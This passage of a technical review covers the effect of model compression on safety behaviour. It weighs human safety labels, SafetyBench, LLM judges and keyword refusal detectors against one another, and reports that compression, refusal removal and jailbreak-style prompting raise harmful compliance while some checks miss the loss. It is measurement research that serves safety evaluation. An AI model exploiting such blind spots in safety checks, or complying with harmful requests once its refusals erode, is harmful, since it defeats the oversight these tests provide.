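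Arena (2026) still listed both models in November 2026, at ranks 252 and 255 of 427, but the order of two models this close means little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on the site. The small estimated difference in win rate is more informative than the ranks.

### Studies since 2024

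Few blinded human studies have compared a chat model with its own compressed copy, and recent research has mostly used automated judges instead. *QUASAR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to work at 2 bits per weight, used a 70-billion-weight Llama model to compare the original and compressed models' answers to 128 real user prompts. On a scale from −1 (the judge always prefers the original) to 1 (it always prefers the compressed model), the compressed Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.46 and the compressed Qwen3-4B scored −0.30, equivalent to win rates of 27% and 35%. Both results were well outside the margin of error. The compressed models were no more repetitive than the originals, so a simple check for repeated words would not have detected the loss.

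*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used a language model to rate each answer separately on a seven-point scale. To measure how much the ratings varied without compression, Kaplan ran the unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts. The average difference between the two sets of ratings was 0.05 points, which was consistent with zero. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B was equivalent to the original within a tolerance of 0.3 points in both English and Chinese. A 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

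The 4-bit result can be consistent with the human preference for the original Command R+ because a small average loss in ratings can visibly lower a win rate. The difference between ratings of two answers from Kaplan's unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. If differences follow a normal distribution with that spread, an average loss of only 0.09 points would lower the win rate to 46.2%, the 4-bit Command R+'s win rate in the human comparison. A version that lost 0.2 points could still pass Kaplan's equivalence test, but its win rate would be about 42%, as low as the French and Japanese headline results. This comparison is rough because the models, prompts and raters differed.

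Kaplan also tries to reconcile the results of Marchisio and colleagues with those of Borgersen and Goodwin (2025). In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin quantized the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and found no disproportionate loss in languages other than English on automatic tests. One of Kaplan's explanations is that large models tolerate 4-bit quantization better than small ones, but this does not explain why raters disliked the 4-bit Command R+, which is larger than Llama 3.3. Kaplan's other explanation, that automatic tests are less sensitive than raters, fits better. Borgersen and Goodwin acknowledge that their tests could not measure how natural the writing sounded, and that they would have needed native speakers to judge this.

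The lack of human evidence also matters for translation. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026) compares compressed translation models using automatic quality scores and tests whether the differences could be due to chance. Two 8-bit versions stayed close to the original, while the 4-bit versions showed larger losses on some scores. The paper warns that these results "are not claims of human-perceptible loss". Human readers would have to judge the translations to establish whether a statistically significant drop in score is noticeable.

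### Why preference does not measure safety

These comparisons all test whether compression makes answers worse in general, and a preference test can miss a change in refusals even if it includes some dangerous prompts. Suppose that five of 150 prompts ask for help with a crime, and that the original model refuses all five and the compressed version complies with all five. If the models are otherwise equally good, each wins 72.5 of the other 145 comparisons on average. The compressed version's win rate is then 51.7% if raters reward compliance and 48.3% if they reward refusal. Both are within one standard error of 50%, so the test would miss the loss of all five refusals.

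Using only dangerous prompts would make the change visible, but raters looking for helpful answers might still reward compliance. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes strong user preferences for certain response lengths and formats, so a dangerous answer could also beat a safe one because it is longer or better organised.

Pairwise comparison is particularly unsuited to detecting bias. Suppose two job applicants with the same qualifications ask what salary to request, and the compressed model suggests a lower figure to the one with a foreign-sounding name. A rater who sees one applicant's question, with an answer from each model, may find both answers reasonable. To detect the bias, someone has to compare the same model's answers to the two applicants.

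## Human labels of safe and unsafe answers

Labelling each answer as safe or unsafe avoids the main difficulty with preference tests, in which people must decide whether a dangerous answer is more helpful than a refusal. Few researchers have collected such labels for compressed models. One fairly large set comes from *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), for which five linguists labelled 4,268 answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

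Two of the versions were compressed. One used QUIK, a 4-bit method that keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The other used QUIP#, a 2-bit method that replaces small groups of weights with entries from a lookup table. The researchers compared them with the 16-bit original and, as a control, with an uncompressed version whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals. Any good safety test should show that this control is less safe.

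The prompts came from XSafety, an existing set with 200 English prompts for each of 14 kinds of risk. The researchers asked GPT-4o ten times how likely it was, from 0 to 100, to deflect or refuse each prompt, and dropped prompts that averaged below 50. They then removed poorly written prompts by hand and named the remaining 1,067 OpenSafetyMini. Because of this selection, the results describe sensitive requests rather than everyday use.

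All five linguists had experience judging the safety of model answers, and the researchers paid them four times the minimum wage. Each linguist labelled every answer and saw the models in a random order, though the paper doesn't mention hiding the models' names. "Error" meant gibberish or repeated text, and "ambiguous" meant the linguist could not decide. The guidelines defined "unsafe" broadly, to include help with crime, encouragement of suicide, stereotypes, and reckless advice about marriage or investments.

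| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |
| Refusals removed (not compressed) | 58.67% | 37.03% | 2.75% | 1.53% |

The share of unsafe answers nearly doubled in the 2-bit version. If we treat the prompts as independent, the rise of 6.1 points is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise of 0.4 points at 4 bits is well within the standard error of about 1.2 points. QUIK may have had no effect on safety, but the data would also fit a real increase of up to about 2.7 points, which is more than a third of the original's unsafe share.

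The 2-bit version's share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points, and almost half of that drop came from an increase in answers labelled "error", which were broken rather than dangerous. A test that recorded only whether an answer was harmful might have counted these as safe. In an extreme example from *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), automatic toxicity scores for a heavily pruned model dropped close to zero because its output was no longer language.

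The linguists did not always agree. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The linguists' alpha was 0.623. Across the four versions, about 80% of the labels were "safe" and 16% were "unsafe", so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would disagree on about 34% of answers. An alpha of 0.623 implies that two linguists typically disagreed on about 13%, assuming the figure covers all four versions together. That is twice the rise in unsafe answers at 2 bits. However, the same five people labelled every version, so a strict or lenient rater would have shifted the unsafe share of every version in the same direction. An alpha of 0.623 is also not unusual for this kind of work. In *Red Teaming Multimodal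 Language Models* (2025), where 17 people rated the harmfulness of answers, alpha was 0.799 overall but ranged from 0.534 to 0.818 depending on the model.

### A multiple-choice safety test of the same models

Kharinaev and colleagues tested the same four models on SafetyBench (*SafetyBench*, 2023), a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. They used the English version, put five worked examples in each prompt and scored the options by likelihood.

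| Version | Unsafe answers, human labels | SafetyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.36% | 73.9 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 7.77% | 74.6 |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 13.45% | 54.7 |
| Refusals removed (not compressed) | 37.03% | 73.9 |

Removing the refusals made unsafe answers five times as common but did not change the SafetyBench score. The 2-bit version lost 19.2 points on SafetyBench, although its share of unsafe answers rose by only 6.1 points. A team that used SafetyBench to choose between these two versions would pick the one without refusals, which gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as the 2-bit version.

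SafetyBench tests what a model knows about safety, not how it behaves. A model can correctly pick the option saying that it is wrong to read someone else's email, then help a user do it. Removing a model's refusals changes how it behaves but doesn't necessarily affect what it knows. Rounding its weights to 2 bits, however, damages its abilities in general, including its ability to answer questions about safety.

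The identical scores of 73.9 are partly a coincidence, because large changes in different subjects cancelled out. On questions about illegal activities, the version without refusals scored 70.5 and the original scored 46.4. On ethics, mental health, physical health and privacy, the version without refusals scored 4.7 to 9.7 points lower than the original. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that loosening a model's safety constraints may help it reason about ethically difficult subjects. This does not explain why the QUIK version, which the linguists found about as safe as the original, also gained 18.1 points on illegal activities. All five compressed versions of Llama tested scored higher than the original on that subject, so the original may have scored low because of how it handles such questions in multiple-choice form. QUIK's slightly higher average also depends on this subject, since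 it averaged 2.7 points lower than the original on the other six.

The control shows that SafetyBench can miss a large loss of refusals, but it does not show that compression causes such a loss. The researchers' other results are more favourable to the test. They used an automated judge to label answers from ten compressed models, five based on Llama and five on Mistral-7B-Instruct. SafetyBench ranked the Mistral models in the same order as the judge, apart from one tie, and the Llama models in the same order except for one reversed pair. This fits the claim in *SafetyBench* that a model's understanding of safety correlates with the safety of what it writes.

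SafetyBench scores were much less informative about how far the share of safe answers fell. Llama compressed to 2 bits with AQLM, another lookup-table method, lost 14.1 points on SafetyBench, while its share of safe answers fell by 4.0 points. Mistral compressed with the same method lost only 2.8 points on SafetyBench, but its share of safe answers fell by 6.9 points. SafetyBench is therefore useful for spotting models that compression has damaged generally, but it cannot replace checking what they write.

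The version without refusals is also an imperfect control, because removing the refusals evidently changed more than the model's willingness to comply. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, its share of answers containing the correct one fell from 68.4% to 58.7%, below the 2-bit version's 61.7%.

### The language-model judge's verdict on the same answers

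The automated judge was Gemma 2 27B, a language model from Google. It read each prompt and answer, worked through a list of questions about whether the answer made sense, and chose one of the linguists' four labels. On the four versions that people had also labelled, it gave these results:

| Version | Safe, linguists | Safe, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 93.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 90.8% | 93.3% |
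| 2-bit QUIP# | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Refusals removed (not compressed) | 58.7% | 63.3% |

The judge ranked the versions in the same order as the linguists did and, unlike SafetyBench, clearly separated the version without refusals from the rest. But it underestimated the damage at 2 bits, measuring a fall of 8.8 points in safe answers compared with the linguists' 11.8. The published judge results also combine unsafe, ambiguous and broken answers, so they don't show how much of the fall came from unsafe answers.

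Kharinaev and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the human labels 92% of the time on examples where the linguists agreed with one another, which are the easier cases. About 80% of all the human labels were "safe", so a judge that called every answer safe would agree with about 80% of them.

With that caution, the judge's results extend the study beyond the two compressed models that people labelled. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, whose share of safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ was the safest for Mistral, at 83.1%. The labels for one QUIK model are therefore weak evidence about QUIK in general. The results also depended on the prompts. The version without refusals was 29.8 points less safe than the original on OpenSafetyMini, but only 10.4 points less safe on the full XSafety set, because easy prompts that nearly every version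 answers safely reduce the difference.

### Separating quantization from random noise

In a November 2026 study, Kaya altered the weights of small chat models by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns. Kaya traced changes in compliance to the particular pattern of rounding errors.

In the earlier rounding example, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 became 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the errors were 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. Kaya made several kinds of fake rounding error from real ones like these:

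- **Reversed error** subtracts each error instead of adding it, giving 0.70, −0.36, 0.14 and 0.08.
- **Shuffled error** keeps the same set of errors but assigns them to different weights within each group of 64.
- **Random noise** replaces the errors with draws from a normal distribution, scaled so that each row of the weight table changes by the same overall amount.

Kaya also halved and doubled the real error. If refusals were simply fragile, all disturbances of the same size should move compliance in the same direction. The table shows the change in compliance from the 16-bit original, in percentage points, based on an automated judge's labels. Qwen was given the opening of a compliant reply, and Llama was given prompts designed to get around refusals.

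| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shift grew with the size of the real error. Neither reversed version differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit version. The six shuffled and random versions had an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. These results are good evidence that the pattern of the errors matters.

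It is weaker evidence that rounding does something noise cannot. Kaya's main test compared the real error with the average of the six fake ones, but individual fake errors also moved Llama by up to 7.3 points. Their standard deviation was about 5 points, so the real shift of −10.3 was less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen, the real shift was almost three standard deviations away. Rounding may act like a single random error that can move a model's result in either direction, and six fake errors are too few to rule this out for Llama.

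The half-size error in Llama raised the average negative log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token, a 0.5% rise in perplexity, yet compliance fell by 5.8 points. A likelihood check can therefore reveal little about a change in compliance. The 4-bit Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, compared with 9.5% for the original, so lower compliance does not mean that the model had become better at recognising danger. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests in advance, so it needs confirmation.

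### A shift of 19.4 points or 6.2?

Only one of Kaya's tests, the one that supplied the opening of a compliant reply, has human labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose by 19.4 points according to the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) and by 6.2 points according to the judge (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8).

The threefold difference depends heavily on a few replies. Each of the 562 prompts had one reply from the original model and one from the 4-bit version. Kaya labelled every pair on which the judge's two verdicts differed, plus random samples of the other pairs, then weighted the samples to represent all the prompts.

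| Judge's verdict on the two replies | Prompts | Pairs Kaya labelled | Prompts represented by each labelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one harmful | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| Both harmful | 68 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Neither harmful | 393 | 25 | 15.7 |

Among the 101 pairs in the top row, where the judge's labels for the two replies differed, Kaya found 34 in which only the 4-bit reply was harmful and 9 in which only the original's was. The difference of 25 prompts is 4.4% of the total, smaller than the 35 prompts, or 6.2%, given by the judge's labels on the same pairs. About 15 points of the 19.4-point shift therefore come from the 50 sampled pairs in the other two rows.

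The published total matches a net difference of two pairs in the middle row and five in the bottom row:

(25 + 2 × 2.72 + 5 × 15.72) / 562 = 19.4%

Relabelling one reply in the bottom row could move the estimate by 2.8 points, which explains why the interval is so wide.

Part of the gap may also come from different standards for what counts as harmful. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit model's replies reached that limit. Many started with something like a refusal and had just begun to comply when they were cut off. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge usually required the reply to contain the harmful content itself.

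Kaya was the only annotator, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed. The labelling page hid which model had written each reply and shuffled their order, but it showed both replies together. Seeing one could have influenced the label for the other, and any habit of looking for contrasts would have affected the quantity the study measured. If human and automated labels agreed poorly, Kaya planned to label another 100 pairs on which the judge's verdicts matched. Agreement was poor for two of the three models, but Kaya did not label the extra pairs, which would have narrowed the interval.

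The evidence for the direction of the shift is stronger than the evidence for its size. If the 4-bit version had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 9 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. Labels from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, also showed a rise, of 11.0 points. For the other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the human labels gave changes of +0.7 and −4.0 points in this test, neither significant. Because the comparison with random noise used only the judge, no human labels yet confirm that the particular pattern of rounding errors caused the shift.

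### Smaller hand-labelled samples

An earlier study, *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024), compared people's labels with an automated judge's on an older model, Vicuna 13B. It used 56 questions, covering seven topics at eight levels of severity. When the questions were asked directly, human annotators counted 19 successful attempts to get an answer from the original model, 25 from its AWQ version and 22 from its GPTQ version. A GPT judge found 17 cases of full compliance for the original and 18 for each quantized version.

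The rise of six questions with AWQ, from 33.9% to 44.6%, is only slightly more than one standard error. Many of the questions are harmless, such as how to take a shot of espresso at home, and the researchers' own scale classes the lower four levels as legal and ethical, so answering more questions like these is not a safety regression. Kharinaev and colleagues list this study as using expert evaluation, but Belkhiter and colleagues do not describe the annotators' qualifications or any blinding.

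With few labels, it can be impossible to tell whether a change is a rise or a fall. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used 51 hand-labelled replies to check whether 4-bit quantization had changed harmful compliance within groups of replies that automated classifiers had labelled alike. It estimated a rise of 4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to 31.0.

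Xu and colleagues, who compressed models' caches instead of their weights, found closer agreement between human and automated labels than Kaya did. Two members of the research team labelled 200 replies from four models without seeing the model's name, its compression setting or the classifier's label. They agreed with each other on 95% of the replies, and their final labels matched the classifier's on 94%. Kaya's labels matched the judge's on 78% to 90%, depending on the model. The tasks differed, since Xu and colleagues let replies run to 256 tokens and did not supply the start of each reply.

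Xu and colleagues also report that using the human labels barely changed the share of refusals that compression had turned into compliance. For Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, the share was 15.5% instead of 15.2%. This adds little to the 94% agreement, because 200 replies spread over four models are too few to produce such precise rates. The human-labelled rate of 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B would require about 100 pairs of replies from that model alone. The revised rates must therefore still depend mostly on the classifier's labels. The annotators were also told to label garbled replies as refusals, so a model that produced gibberish would have looked safe in this test, whereas OpenSafetyMini's linguists would have marked its replies as errors.

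## How automated judges and detectors err on compressed models

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most safety tests of compressed models use software to label the replies, either a keyword list or a language model. Testing what a model writes can reveal problems that likelihood scores miss, but the software mislabels some replies. The comparison can still be useful if the software is wrong equally often about the original and the compressed model, but if compression changes the software's error rate, that change can be mistaken for a change in the model's safety.

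*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026) looked for this problem in eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. It compared the 16-bit originals with 8-bit LLM.int8() and 4-bit NF4 versions, using the same prompts and questions at every precision.

### How a detector can create an effect

Suppose a program labels each reply as a refusal or not. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. The measured refusal rate adds the refusals that the program catches to the other replies that it counts by mistake:

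measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and the refusal detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 66%. If the compressed model refuses just as often but in less familiar words, so that sensitivity falls to 0.7, the measured rate becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 58%. A tester would report that compression had lowered the refusal rate by eight percentage points, although the model still refuses 80% of the requests.

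The same kind of error can hide a real loss. If the true refusal rate fell from 80% to 70% while sensitivity rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the measured rate would stay at 66%.

Abbas and colleagues subtract the equation for the original model from the one for the compressed model. With s and c for the sensitivity and specificity on the original model, the result is

measured change = (s + c − 1) × true change + (change in s) × new true rate − (change in c) × (1 − new true rate)

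If s and c don't change, only the first term remains. In the example, s + c − 1 is 0.7, so a real fall of ten points would appear as a fall of seven. Constant error rates can therefore shrink an effect but can't create one, and they can't reverse one as long as the program does better than chance. Error rates that change with compression can create an effect or reverse one.

### The standard correction and its limits

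Solving the first equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original model in the example, this is (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or the correct 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the same correction for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled.

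The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the replies under test. A tester who calibrates only on the original model would use a sensitivity of 0.8 for the compressed model too, and get (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or 68.6%. The correction would then increase the false loss from 8 points to 11.4.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this distortion grows as s + c − 1 approaches zero. On a set of biology questions, one judge's s + c − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's calibration for both could make the more accurate model appear less accurate, with apparently high confidence. An original model and its compressed copy probably write more alike than these two models did, but their accuracy usually differs less too, so a smaller error is enough to reverse their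 ranking.

Calibrating separately on each version avoids this bias but requires many labels. Suppose people label 100 refusals and 100 other replies from each version in the example. The corrected difference between the versions would have a standard error of about 8 points by the formula that Lee and colleagues use, even with unlimited test prompts. The tester could not distinguish the false 8-point loss from a real one.

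The estimator also gives impossible negative rates when the measured rate is below 1 − specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative, because specificity was estimated from only three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction could recover them. This problem arises in safety tests whenever harmful replies are rare, as they are for many well-trained chat models.

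### Lost keywords and harmful replies

For their safety test, Abbas and colleagues used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an existing test set. They first used a common type of refusal detector, which counts a reply as a refusal if its first 200 characters contain any of 30 phrases, such as "I can't". Two annotators then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench instructions, without seeing which model or precision had produced them. Their agreement before adjudication was a kappa of 0.380, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the final labels are an imperfect standard.

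The detector found only 33.3% of the refusals in the AdvBench sample. It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the keyword list contained only straight ones. It missed others because the reply opened with a long preamble and refused after the first 200 characters. Fixing both problems raised the share of refusals found to 80.0%, although one in five replies flagged by the corrected detector was still not a refusal.

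The 33.3% figure exaggerates the usual error because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies with these two faults. Without them, the original detector found 60.0% of refusals. Across all the AdvBench replies, it flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected version did.

To estimate the real effect of compression, the researchers sorted all the replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector flagged them as refusals and whether Llama Guard flagged them as unsafe. They used the human labels to estimate what share of each group were refusals and what share were harmful, then applied those shares to the number of replies in each group at each precision. They also ran WildGuard, a larger safety classifier with seven billion weights.

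| Measure, all eight models together | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected keyword detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusals, adjusted to human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, adjusted to human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The refusal rate measured by the detector fell by 4.7 points. About 2.6 of those points were refusals that became harmful replies, and 1.0 were refusals that became replies that neither refused nor caused harm. The other 1.1 points were still refusals, but the detector missed them. A tester who assumed that every lost refusal was a harmful reply would have overstated the increase in harmful replies by about 80%.

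The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance, 1.7 to 3.5 points, assumes that humans would label the same share of each group harmful at both precisions. If that share were 2.6 points lower in every group at 4 bits, the rise would disappear. The researchers' 51 labelled replies from these two precisions are too few to test this assumption. The direction of the change in refusals is better supported, because WildGuard and the corrected detector agreed on it in all eight models.

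The average also depends heavily on one model family. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points at 4 bits, which accounts for half of the average fall. The three SmolLM2 models together account for 86%. Gemma-3-1B's rate fell by 6.2 points, and the other four models' rates changed by no more than 1.2 points. At 8 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate was 10.2 points higher than the original model's, so these results don't support a general rule about how quantization affects refusals.

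Averaging across models can hide large changes in how often they wrongly refuse harmless requests. By WildGuard's labels, the average rate barely changed at 4 bits, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but the rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### A scoring rule that reverses the result

Measurement errors can also change with compression when the model writes nothing. Abbas and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions in the cloze form, which scores each full answer separately, and in the lettered form, which scores only the letters. One test was HaluEval, in which the model must prefer a correct answer to a made-up one. These are the results for the 4-bit version of SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 questions:

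| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, log-probability averaged over tokens | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer listed first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

After quantization, the model's score for recognising made-up answers rose sharply, fell sharply or stayed the same, depending on the scoring rule. The two cloze rules differ only in whether they divide an answer's score by its length. Most of the 9.8-point gain therefore depends on how the scoring handles length, so it is poor evidence that the quantized model recognises false answers better.

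The lettered results partly reflect a preference for certain answer positions. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second, so it chose the first option almost every time. In all eight cases, quantization to 4 bits changed how often the model chose the first option, by up to 11.0 points. If the correct answer always comes first, a stronger preference for that position looks like an improvement in accuracy.

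The researchers compared cloze and lettered scoring on 64 changes, one for each combination of eight models, two compressed versions of each and four sets of questions. The changes measured by the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.10, which is too low for random error alone to explain. When the researchers repeatedly split the questions in half, the measured changes had a reliability of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. Two measures of the same thing with those reliabilities could correlate at up to √(0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.77. Averaging the lettered scores over rotated orders, so that each option appeared once in every position, raised the correlation only to 0.13, so position preference cannot be the whole explanation.

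Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, adjusted for length in more than one way. Their results show that cloze scoring alone is not enough. Of ten significant changes in accuracy under the length-averaged rule, only one remained significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules. Lettered scoring also gave four of the eight original models higher scores on the school science questions in ARC-Easy. The study included no model above two billion weights, so it does not show that lettered MMLU scores for models such as Llama 2 70B are equally unreliable.

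A shift in preferred answers also explains the largest apparent loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a set of yes-or-no questions, 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-135M's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.154. The model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones before or after quantization, but its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%. After the researchers removed that shift, the quantized model's gap was 0.031 smaller than the original model's.

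### Answers that depend on other prompts

Software usually processes prompts in batches, and with LLM.int8(), the other prompts in a batch can change a model's answer. Abbas and colleagues rearranged the batches for 500 HaluEval questions in six models. This changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% of the 16-bit ones. In two of the models, rearranging the batches changed more answers than quantizing to 8 bits did.

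The cause is how LLM.int8() rounds activations. Changing a batch's shape alters the numerical results slightly even at 16 bits, but usually too little to affect an answer. Rounding can enlarge such a difference, since an activation of 3.4999 steps rounds to 3 while one of 3.5001 rounds to 4. When the researchers kept activations at 16 bits, the effect disappeared. The NF4 versions, which round only the weights, changed at most 0.4% of their answers.

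Running the same test twice would not reveal the problem, because an identical batch gives identical answers. Some of the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted in 8-bit bitsandbytes models, which use LLM.int8(), may therefore have come from the batches, although their models were much larger.

Written replies varied even more. When the researchers shuffled the AdvBench prompts, only 4% of the 8-bit SmolLM2-1.7B's replies stayed the same, compared with 92% at 16 bits. The refusal label changed for 35 of the 520 prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the 8-bit model's refusal rate was 9.2 points above the original's in one order and 10.0 points above it in the other. But a tester listing the prompts that the 8-bit model no longer refused would have got a different list from each order.

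### Broken text that passes as harmless

Severe compression causes another kind of error. *Beyond Perplexity* (Zhichao Xu, Ashim Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested 140 compressed versions of four models. In some tests, the models continued a prompt and a classifier rated the text for toxicity or disrespect towards a social group. In others, the models chose from listed answers, and the researchers scored the choice by likelihood.

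The table shows what happened when they removed the smallest 60% of the weights from Llama 2 13B and from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 13B trained further as an assistant. "Disrespectful" is the share of continuations that the classifier rated as showing negative regard for the people in the prompt.

| Measure | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, pruned | Tülu 2, original | Tülu 2, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
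| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 4.88 | 11.84 | 5.34 | 13.47 |
| Disrespectful, gender prompts | 35.3% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 19.7% |
| Disrespectful, religion prompts | 21.5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 18.7% |
| Truthful answers | 33.8% | 38.2% | 58.1% | 80.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 32.3% | 21.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% |

According to the researchers, the pruned Llama appears to have lost nearly all its prejudice because the classifier rated its broken text as inoffensive. The truthfulness scores are similarly suspect because an answer that asserts nothing cannot be false. When the researchers also required answers to be informative, the scores revealed the damage to Llama but not to Tülu. Deleting 60% of Tülu's weights is unlikely to have made it more truthful, even though its score rose.

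Classifiers sometimes rate broken text as harmful. The same pruning made the classifier rate far more of Tülu's continuations as disrespectful. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of this increase was real disrespect and how much was the classifier misreading damaged sentences. Other pruning methods also raised Llama's toxicity ratings. On one set of prompts, the original model scored 9.4%, while versions with 60% of their weights removed scored 11.0% (SparseGPT) and 11.2% (Wanda).

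On the multiple-choice tests, bias generally stayed level or rose as the researchers removed more weights, except when they chose weights by size alone, removing the smallest. They concluded that compression can unintentionally reduce harm in generated text while making biased choices more common. The finding about biased choices is more convincing, because broken sentences can make generated text seem less harmful but don't obscure which answer a model picks.

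But forced-choice tests have measurement problems too. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias test, Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered "unknown" 0.6% of the time under cloze scoring and 47.8% under lettered scoring. A steady average can also hide changes for particular groups. In *Beyond Perplexity*, 8-bit quantization of Llama 2 13B raised the BBQ bias score for age by 9.4 points but lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

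A separate label for gibberish, like the one Kharinaev and colleagues later gave their linguists, can keep a broken model from appearing safe, but it does not help when a program misclassifies a clear refusal.

### Clear refusals that look like compliance

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found that an automated test greatly overstated the damage from compression. They compressed the cache of Qwen2.5-3B by deleting about 70% of its entries, keeping those for the first four tokens and the most recent text. They placed each of 200 harmful requests after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler to imitate a long conversation or document.

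| Measure | Full cache | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, keyword detector | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals, HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals, second language-model judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics and logic questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model still refused to help but no longer used the phrases on the keyword list. A human annotator checked 56 replies on which the keyword detector and the HarmBench classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. A second annotator agreed with the first on 28 of 30 replies. Because people checked only the disagreements, the study could not find harmful replies that both programs missed.

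The false alarm disappeared when the researchers removed the filler or used SnapKV, a method that chooses which cache entries to keep by how much attention the model gives them. It was larger for a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, whose keyword refusals fell from 96.0% to 39.0% while the classifier still counted every reply as a refusal. On the official HarmBench prompts, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, about the same as the 4.5-point fall in keyword refusals. A tester who had learned from the main experiment to ignore falling keyword scores might have dismissed a real loss there.

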